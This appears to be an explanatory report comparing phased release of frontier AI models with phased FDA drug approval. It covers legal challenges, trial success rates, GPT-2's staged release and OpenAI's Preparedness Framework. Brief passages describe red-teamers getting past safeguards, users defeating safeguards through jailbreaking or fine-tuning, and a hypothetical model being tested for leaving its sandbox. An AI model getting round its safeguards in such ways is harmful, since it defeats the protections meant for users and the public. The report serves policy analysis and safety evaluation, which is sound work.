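# Phased testing and release of frontier AI models, and whether courts would uphold it

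## What a phased release regime is made of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. For years the developer decided when to release such a model to the public, largely on evidence it had gathered itself, and outsiders had few ways to object. A phased release regime changes who makes that decision, what evidence it is based on, who can contest it, or some combination of these. It is any arrangement, private or legal, under which a model reaches wider groups of users only after set tests or set periods, much as a new drug goes through trial phases before sale. A gate is the point at which someone decides whether the model may pass to the next stage.

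The idea of phased release predates the current laws and bills. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed AI systems on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with staged release near the closed end. In this account, more openness spreads power and lets more people audit a system, but makes harm harder to control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers choose the level in such schemes. It proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead, and much of the current dispute is about this transfer of control.

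### The seven parts

It is hard to compare a company's blog post with an act of Congress clause by clause. Seven parts make the comparison possible.

1. Which models the regime covers. The threshold may be an amount of computing power, or a score on a test of hacking skill. US export rules have long published theirs, such as key lengths for encryption, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants an equivalent for AI, so that a developer can tell in advance whether a review applies. The US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still counted the models it covers among the unknowns.

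2. Who tests. The developer may do it, or a firm that the developer hires, or a government body. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had taken a new name by the time of the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The same article observes that the large AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or dispense with them, so an evaluator's independence may depend on the company under test.

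3. What the testers measure. A pre-deployment evaluation looks at dangerous capabilities (help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for instance), at the model's behaviour, and at its safeguards. A model may be able to write an attack and still refuse to, so a good result on safeguards is no evidence of a harmless model. Agents, which carry out long tasks without prompting, are harder still. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake on the way.

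4. Who gets access at each stage. Outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) may have the model before the general public does, an arrangement that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes. Trusted access then gives vetted users, such as security teams, early or less restricted use.

5. What the developer must show to pass a gate. This may be a score, or a written argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, which engineers know as a safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. Company policies can be thin on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for proof that its safeguards suffice, because it had defined a process of proof only for models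 that it was not considering for outside release.

6. The default rule, which settles what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline. A bill that two members of the House introduced in November 2026 would let the developer deploy in that case, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the opposite rule the model waits, and a slow or underfunded reviewer has in effect refused it.

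7. What exceptions exist, and what can happen after release. Someone with an urgent need may get the model early, and an authority or the developer may later suspend or withdraw it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries, looks for arrangements of this kind and also for records of actual intervention, since a power on paper may never have had any use.

A regime can leave some of these parts unspecified. De Mooy distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion" largely by how many are specified. A governance process has published thresholds, time limits, results that outsiders can understand, and someone accountable for them. Without those, a developer's chances depend on its relations with the officials in charge.

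### One model through four stages

Suppose a developer has trained a model named Heron. The model, tests and numbers in this example are invented. A government reviewer has 30 days to make a decision at each gate.

| Stage | Who can use Heron | What the developer must show to leave the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 400 of the developer's staff | Heron stays inside its test environment in all of 200 runs |
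| Outside testers | A government laboratory and two private firms | Testers get past the safeguards in no more than 2 of 40 attempts |
| Trusted access | 60 hospitals, utilities and security companies | 60 days without serious misuse |
| General release | Anyone with an account | (The developer keeps monitoring) |

Heron passes the first gate because it never leaves the test environment in 200 runs. The outside testers then get past its safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts, and the reviewer holds it back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for "release gate regulation", lists what a regulator could require after a model fails a gate: more tests, more safeguards around the model, or further training on different data. Heron's developer trains it further and adds a filter that screens requests. In a second round, the testers get past the safeguards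 in 1 of 40 attempts, and Heron moves on to trusted access.

The repair takes three weeks. During that time, criminals lock the computers of a hospital group, which asks to use Heron to help it recover. The reviewer lets four of the hospital's security staff use the model for 14 days, on condition that the developer logs every request. The gate stays shut for everyone else. This exception closely resembles expanded access in drug law, which allows treatment with an unapproved drug outside a trial, with the regulator's permission.

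At the last gate, the evidence is good but the reviewer needs 35 days. If the default rule allows release once the review deadline passes, the developer may release Heron to the public on day 31. Otherwise, the release must wait for the reviewer's decision, and a developer that wants a decision sooner may have to go to court.

### Hosted access and published weights

Everything in Heron's story depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. With hosted access, the file stays on those servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can begin with a few customers, add others, watch for misuse and cut off any account. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends widening access in this way because the provider can update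 or shut down every instance with little disruption, and a flaw discovered while there are few users does less damage. These controls are imperfect. Solaiman notes that users share passwords and screens, and that some attacks require only the ability to send queries.

Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall the model after that. Users can also defeat its safeguards with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaking) or by training it a little further on their own examples (fine-tuning). Suppose that a month after general release someone finds a phrase that gets past Heron's filter. The developer can fix the filter on its own servers the same afternoon, but it can do nothing about copies on other people's machines.

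Withdrawing a model's weights after publication achieves almost nothing, so a phased regime for published weights depends almost entirely on checks before publication. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* suggests that a developer first offer the model on its own servers, then publish the weights once it is confident that the risk is minimal. The developer still has to keep the weights secure during the hosted stage. In 2022 Stability AI gave hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before a planned release of the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

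A release rule has to account for the benefits lost when models are kept closed. Open weights increase transparency, let many more people probe a model for faults, and reduce market concentration, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute that is mostly about the dangers.

### Three sources of force

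A judge may treat two regimes with the same stages and tests very differently, depending on why the developer complies.

A developer that delays a model's release may be following its own policy, as Anthropic was when it decided in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. The free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution restrains only the government, so a user who wants earlier access has no constitutional claim against the developer. The user would have to rely mostly on contract law and whatever the developer promised, and terms of service usually promise little about future models. The policy also gives little protection to outsiders who want a model held back, since the company can generally rewrite it.

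The developer may instead be acting on an agreement with the government or at its request. The order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Later that month, OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that officials were to approve access customer by customer. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

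A lawsuit over a government request must first establish that the government compelled something. This is difficult because the developer agreed to the request, and a user has to show that officials, not the company, kept the model from them. But a request can be unconstitutional even if it is called voluntary. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a system of informal censorship in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and asked for their cooperation. Whether the 2026 review comes close to that depends on the evidence. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and a plaintiff would need to prove that kind of fact. Proof may be hard to get, since the administration declined in November 2026 to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit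 that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Binding law is a statute, regulation or order that the developer must obey. Because it is an official act, a plaintiff can at least ask a court to set it aside. How much a plaintiff can challenge depends on what the law requires, and a licensing regime, which forbids release until an authority approves it, is the most open to challenge. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is also binding, but it relies mainly on disclosure and does not require the state's approval before release. Even so, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's implementation of the act to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

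### The terms a court would use

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs. US courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), its first prior restraint case, the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a law that let a judge permanently bar a newspaper from printing scandalous or defamatory matter. The presumption is heavy but not absolute. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* explains that the Court has accepted permit systems that let officials decide only the time, place and manner of speech, and that it allowed a city to license films under strict safeguards, including a prompt decision by a judge. It is disputed whether releasing an AI model is speech at all.

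Outside prior restraint, a great deal depends on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demands. The syllabus of the US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sorts laws on speech into three groups:

- Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target protected speech for its content. The government must show a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. In Chiles v. Salazar (2026) the Court required this of Colorado, which had used its licensing power to restrict what therapists may discuss with clients.
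- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. An important interest and a substantial connection to it are enough. Paxton itself upheld on this standard a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages.
- Rational basis review applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, and to most laws that have nothing to do with speech. The government needs a legitimate interest and a reasonable link to it, and it usually wins. Tennessee did in United States v. Skrmetti (2025), over its ban on certain medical treatments for minors.

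A plaintiff must first have standing, which requires a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A hospital that loses access to a model it was using has a much stronger claim to standing than a citizen who only thinks the model should be public.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks a rule while the case is going on. The judge mainly considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. These orders can be short-lived. In the Tennessee case, a trial judge blocked part of the law in 2023, and an appeals court suspended that order the same year.

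Speed matters because once a dispute ends, the case becomes moot and the court will not decide it. The US government reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). After that, a suit that asked only for an end to those controls would have had little left to win, unless the plaintiff could persuade the judge that the government might well impose them again.

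The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allows courts to set aside agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary, and to order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. If a statute gave an agency 30 days to review Heron and the agency had not responded after 90, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but not to order a favourable one. The act applies only to agencies, so it does not cover the President's own acts or a company's release policy.

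American courts have already decided cases between an AI developer and the government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that in August 2026 a judge barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from federal business, and found that the administration had punished the company for protected speech. Harris and Cho also report that an appeals court upheld a separate designation that lets the Defense Department remove the company's products from its systems. Both disputes were about what the government buys and uses, and neither court had to decide when a model may be released to the public.

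## Drug approval in phases and the routes to earlier access

Phased drug approval is far older than any phased release regime for AI, and its records are good enough to count how many products pass each stage. In the United States, section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars anyone from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Trials in humans are an exception to that ban, under conditions set out in 21 CFR Part 312 (*Investigational New Drug Application*).

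### Before the first human dose

A drug's sponsor, the company or researcher developing it, first tests it on cells and animals. The sponsor uses these preclinical tests to find which doses cause harm and which organs the drug damages, and then to choose a cautious first dose for people. It is much harder to learn from animals whether the drug will help people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, followed up 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found evidence of progress to human trials for 251 of them (20%). Of the 83 drug therapies whose regulatory outcome the review could establish, three were approved as new drugs for the condition in the animal studies, and another four were, with caveats. Success rates may be higher in other fields of medicine.

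The sponsor then files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and the trial plan, or protocol. Under section 312.40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency clears it earlier or imposes a clinical hold. Investigators may not give the drug to human subjects until the application takes effect. If the FDA does nothing in that time, the trial may begin, so the default at this stage favours the sponsor.

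A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already running. In phase 1, the agency may impose a hold if subjects would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, if the information they receive about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if the sponsor has supplied too little information to judge the risks. In phases 2 and 3, it may also impose a hold on a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its objectives. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records a dispute over that last ground. One commenter wanted it to cover phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can assess a study's safety without asking whether the science is sound, while several others wanted it removed for every phase. The FDA kept it for the later phases only.

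A hold reverses the default, so the sponsor has to wait for the FDA's permission to proceed. The FDA must answer a request to lift the hold within 30 calendar days, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date*, but the hold stays in place if the agency misses that deadline.

### The three phases of trials

The section of the regulations titled *Phases of an investigation* describes the usual sequence. The phases may overlap, and the numbers are only customary.

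| Phase | Usual number of subjects | What the investigators study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients | How the body handles the drug, side effects as the dose rises, and any early sign that it works |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients with the disease | Whether the drug works for a particular use, and its common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Further evidence of effectiveness and safety, enough to weigh benefit against risk and write the label |

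Small early phases limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, but they can detect only common harms. If a drug injures a proportion *p* of the people who take it, the chance of at least one injury among *n* subjects is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an injury that strikes one person in 100, the chance of at least one case is 55% in a phase 1 trial with 80 subjects, and a phase 3 trial with 3,000 subjects is practically certain to produce several. But if the injury strikes one person in 10,000, even the larger trial has only a 26% chance of at least one case, and one case among 3,000 people may look like coincidence.

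### How many drugs get through

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 2014 to 2023 from the commercial database Biomedtracker. The rates are based on 10,954 development programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease.

| Gate | Share that passes | Left from 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.0% | 132 |
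| Phase 3 to application for approval | 55.0% | 73 |
| Application to approval | 91.8% | 67 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067, so on these figures about one in 15 programmes that enter phase 1 ends in approval.

The estimated success rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Using industry trials from 2000 to 2015, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, got 6.9% by multiplying phase rates as above and 13.8% by tracing each programme from start to finish. The gap comes from incomplete records. When a drug had a recorded phase 1 and phase 3 but no recorded phase 2, they inferred in the tracing method that it had passed phase 2, whereas multiplying phase rates leaves that success out. They consider the traced figure closer to the truth, though it may still be somewhat high, because later trials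 can reveal unrecorded successes but not unrecorded failures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also criticise earlier benchmarks for bias in the phase-to-phase method, among other faults, and compare approvals directly with the drugs that entered phase 1.

Success rates vary even more by disease. Wong and colleagues found 3.4% for cancer programmes and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious disease. Counting only the main disease for which a company was developing each drug raised the overall rate from 13.8% to 21.6%. IQVIA (2026), a data company that works for the drug industry, reports that success rates have been steady in recent years but development times have grown longer.

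In these statistics, a programme fails a phase when its sponsor does not take it further, so the other 93% should not be read as dangerous drugs that the FDA kept off the market. Chancellor names poor commercial prospects as a leading reason for stopping. He also reports that the phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the most recent three years, because companies now look for signs of effectiveness in phase 1 and abandon weak candidates sooner. The FDA rejects few of the approval applications it receives. Its influence is mostly indirect, because sponsors know what evidence it will demand and stop when they no longer expect to produce it.

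### Approval and monitoring after sale

To sell the drug, the sponsor must show that it is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Section 505(d) defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean at least two convincing trials. Congress made clear in 1997 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence can be enough.

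The FDA is even more flexible about trial evidence for very rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a large trial. Clinical Leader (2025) describes an FDA process under which the one trial may be single-arm, in which every subject receives the drug and there is no comparison group. Strong supporting data must accompany the trial, and the statutory standard stays the same. In August 2025 the FDA let the company Rezolute replace a randomised phase 3 trial with a single-arm study of as few as 16 patients, according to BioSpace's *FDA flexibility isn’t absent but evolving regulations come with growing pains*. Several patients had already done well on the drug through expanded access.

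The FDA aims to decide most applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, or six if the drug gets priority. If the agency misses the target, the company still cannot sell the drug, because the law has required approval before sale since 1962. Delay at this stage therefore works against the sponsor, unlike delay at the start of trials. The agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*.

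Monitoring continues after approval, partly because trials miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. ACRP's *The Four Phases of Clinical Trials* (2016) lists long-term side effects, interactions with other drugs, and groups left out of earlier trials as subjects for studies at this stage, often called phase 4. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and the agency can order further studies, add warnings or withdraw its approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

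### Earlier approval in return for later evidence

A trial that measures survival may take many years. The FDA can decide sooner under accelerated approval, which it created by regulation in 1992 and Congress later wrote into section 506(c). This route lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to the patient. The drug must treat a serious condition and improve on available treatments. In most cases the sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or the sponsor neglects it. Seven of the 50 new drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024 used this route, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 50 novel drugs in 2024*.

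The later evidence has often been slow or disappointing. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not finish withdrawing approval until April 2023. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them, yet the FDA had given regular approval to 29. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a government watchdog found problems in the programme. Since December 2022 the FDA has had the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, while the sponsor still has a strong reason to hurry.

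Emergency use authorisation lowers the standard of evidence further. Section 564 lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. The agency needs reason to believe that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The authorisation is temporary, so a maker that wants to keep selling the product eventually needs ordinary approval. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, based on a phase 3 trial of about 44,000 people, and fully approved it the following August after longer follow-up. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients in March 2020 on far weaker evidence, and revoked the authorisation that June.

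### Expanded access

Expanded access lets particular patients receive a drug that is still investigational, whereas accelerated approval and emergency authorisation make a product available to everyone it is meant to treat. Section 561 of the statute and sections 312.300 to 312.320 of the regulations set the criteria for expanded access, and the agency's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2025) gives updated guidance on them. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no comparable or satisfactory alternative, and the possible benefit must justify the risks. Supplying the drug must also not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval, since a patient who can get the drug anyway has less reason to join a trial and perhaps receive a placebo.

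The rules distinguish three sizes of patient group:

- A single patient, whose doctor usually applies. The doctor must judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient cannot get it through a trial.
- An intermediate-size group, which Arnall Golden Gregory's *Let It Grow*, a law firm's summary, says may be any number of patients above one. As the number grows, the sponsor should ask the FDA about moving to a treatment application.
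- Widespread use under a treatment application or protocol. The FDA allows this only while a controlled trial for the same use is in progress, or once the trials are complete and the sponsor is actively seeking approval.

Several parties can block a request. The manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, and the law does not require it to. Patients have sued over this, with results that bear on what AI users could win. The doctor must be willing to treat the patient. The FDA then has up to 30 days to stop a non-emergency request, and FDA's *For Physicians* explains that an ethics board must approve and the patient must give informed consent before treatment begins. In an emergency, the FDA can give permission by telephone.

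The FDA allowed 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests for earlier access, or 99%, from fiscal year 2019 to 2023, according to *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), an article by FactCheck.org. FDA tables for fiscal 2021 show 2,261 single-patient applications but only 11 for intermediate-size groups and two for widespread use. However, a single widespread-use application can cover thousands of people, and companies can also add a group to an existing trial application.

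The 99% overstates a patient's chance of getting the drug, because it leaves out requests that the manufacturer turned down. A doctor normally needs the manufacturer's agreement before applying to the agency. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to say no. The FDA's approval isn't automatic either. In fiscal 2018 its centre for biological products allowed only 52 of 123 non-emergency requests for single patients. FDA's *Expanded Access (compassionate use) submission data* attributes the low rate to a large number of requests for one product, which the agency judged unreasonably risky or had too little information about. Excluding those requests, the centre allowed 91%. The agency can also use confidential results from other patients, which the doctor has never seen, to ask for changes to a treatment plan.

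### The Right to Try Act

Supporters of the Right to Try Act of 2018 saw the FDA as an obstacle between dying patients and promising drugs. The act, section 561B of the statute, lets some patients get unapproved drugs without the agency's permission. Patients qualify if they have a life-threatening disease, have no approved treatments left to try, and have a doctor's certificate that they cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed phase 1 but must not be approved for any use. It must also still be in active development, and either be in a trial meant to support its effectiveness or be before the FDA for approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. A drug under a clinical hold is ineligible, according to the FDA's *Right to Try*, so the agency keeps some control over which drugs patients can get this way.

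The act removes the FDA's case-by-case review and the requirement that an ethics board approve the treatment. It also limits how the FDA can use bad outcomes when later deciding whether to approve the drug, and protects manufacturers and doctors from most lawsuits. The patient must still consent in writing, and the manufacturer must still agree.

Manufacturers reported using the route for 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, and these yearly counts in FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* add up to 21. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) confirms that companies must also tell the agency how many patients they treated, but the agency does not publish that number and did not give it to FactCheck.org. President Donald Trump has repeatedly claimed that the act saved thousands of lives, but the White House offered no evidence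 when FactCheck.org asked.

The low use of Right to Try fits the figures for expanded access, since removing the FDA's veto changes little if the agency was already allowing 99% of requests and manufacturers can still refuse. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on early access at New York University, told FactCheck.org that a large company seeking approval has little incentive to bypass the agency that will decide whether to approve its drug. Doctors also seem to prefer expanded access. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, which *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* also cites, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried Right to Try. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who supported the act, now says that it failed but that it helped indirectly by publicizing expanded access and putting pressure on the FDA to simplify the application.

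The European Union leaves most decisions about early access to its member states. Under Article 83 of Regulation 726/2004, a state may run a compassionate use programme for a group of patients with a life-threatening, long-lasting or seriously debilitating disease that no authorised medicine treats satisfactorily. The drug must be in clinical trials or under review for authorisation. The European Medicines Agency may recommend how to use the drug and which patients should get it, but its recommendations do not bind the states. Doctors can also obtain an unauthorised medicine for an individual patient under national rules.

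### What phasing prevents and what delay costs

Thalidomide is the usual example of the harm that review before sale can prevent. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on the market in West Germany. Applications then took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, including about 17 in the United States. American women were exposed partly because the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials, which the law then barely regulated.

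Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring positive approval before sale, FDA supervision of trials, and proof that a drug works. The thalidomide case is strong evidence for the first two requirements but much weaker evidence for the third, because the drug worked as a sedative.

The later failure of Pfizer's torcetrapib is a better argument for large trials. The drug raised "good" cholesterol in phase 2, and many cardiologists expected it to prevent heart attacks. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped a phase 3 trial of about 15,000 people after 82 people taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group had died. A regulator that had accepted the cholesterol result as sufficient would have allowed the drug to be sold.

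The best-known estimate of the cost of regulation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, and found that fewer than half that many did. He found little sign that the law had reduced waste on ineffective drugs, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

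The decline had begun before 1962, however, so the law cannot explain all of it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent effectiveness requirement in the 1960s. It found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. That suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline, and that something common to both countries, such as a shortage of promising ideas, caused the rest. Peltzman's estimate of benefits is also open to doubt, because it relied on what people were willing to buy. Patients often cannot tell whether a drug is helping them, which is a large part of the reason for requiring trials.

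In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines for its reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found more safety problems after sale among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. Extra reviewers and hard deadlines may therefore have quite different effects, even though both shorten the wait. Review is a small part of the time it takes to bring a drug to market. Norstella's *Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index* puts median development time at 9.3 years for the companies it tracks, up from 8.4 five years earlier.

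Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, set wrong approvals directly against wrong refusals. A trial conventionally allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. Raising that chance, written α, lets more useless drugs through but lowers β, the chance of rejecting a drug that works. In simplified form, the regulator should choose the α that minimises

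*p*₀ · α · *c*₁ + *p*₁ · β(α) · *c*₂

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities that a candidate drug is useless or effective, *c*₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug, and *c*₂ is the harm from refusing an effective one. Using data on the burden of each disease, they calculated a best α of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than current practice.

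On this model, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and too lenient about others, and a single threshold cannot suit both. The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact numbers, which depend on the share of candidate drugs that work. A looser threshold would probably lower that share, because companies would find it worthwhile to bring weaker drugs to trial.

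## Staged release by developers, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

AI developers that release a model in stages have mostly decided for themselves what evidence they need before releasing it, whereas a regulator decides this for drug companies. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment and concedes that other researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI hoped that the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

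### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the larger versions wrote more coherent text. Anyone could download a version once it was out, so the stages controlled how capable the public model was, rather than who could use it.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew at the time |
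|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own judgement that the larger sizes were riskier |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and people had found good uses for the first size |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times* |
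| November | 1.5 billion | Readers gave its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the previous size. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI adopted this timetable after February, and MIT Technology Review dates its move to a "staged release" to May. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research groups after long negotiations over the legal terms. One group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text written by the largest version, but in August the company had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

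Neither result stopped the final release. Other developers had released larger models since August, so by then the delay cannot have done much to limit access to such models. OpenAI said it kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test case of staged release.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI found when it monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2. Some people were discussing how to misuse the model, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage of the February announcement. They showed little technical understanding, and few had explicit plans. The search could not rule out misuse by governments or other skilled groups, who are much harder to observe. The delay may therefore have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and it is impossible to tell which from one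 model with nothing to compare it with. AI researchers had disagreed from the start over whether OpenAI was being prudent or seeking publicity.

### Thresholds instead of a timetable

Company policies now tie release to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds:

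- High, for a model that significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model.
- Critical, for a model that creates a new kind of danger. The safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

Testers first estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model by using the best tools available to measure the capabilities of a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides,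 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The rules let OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

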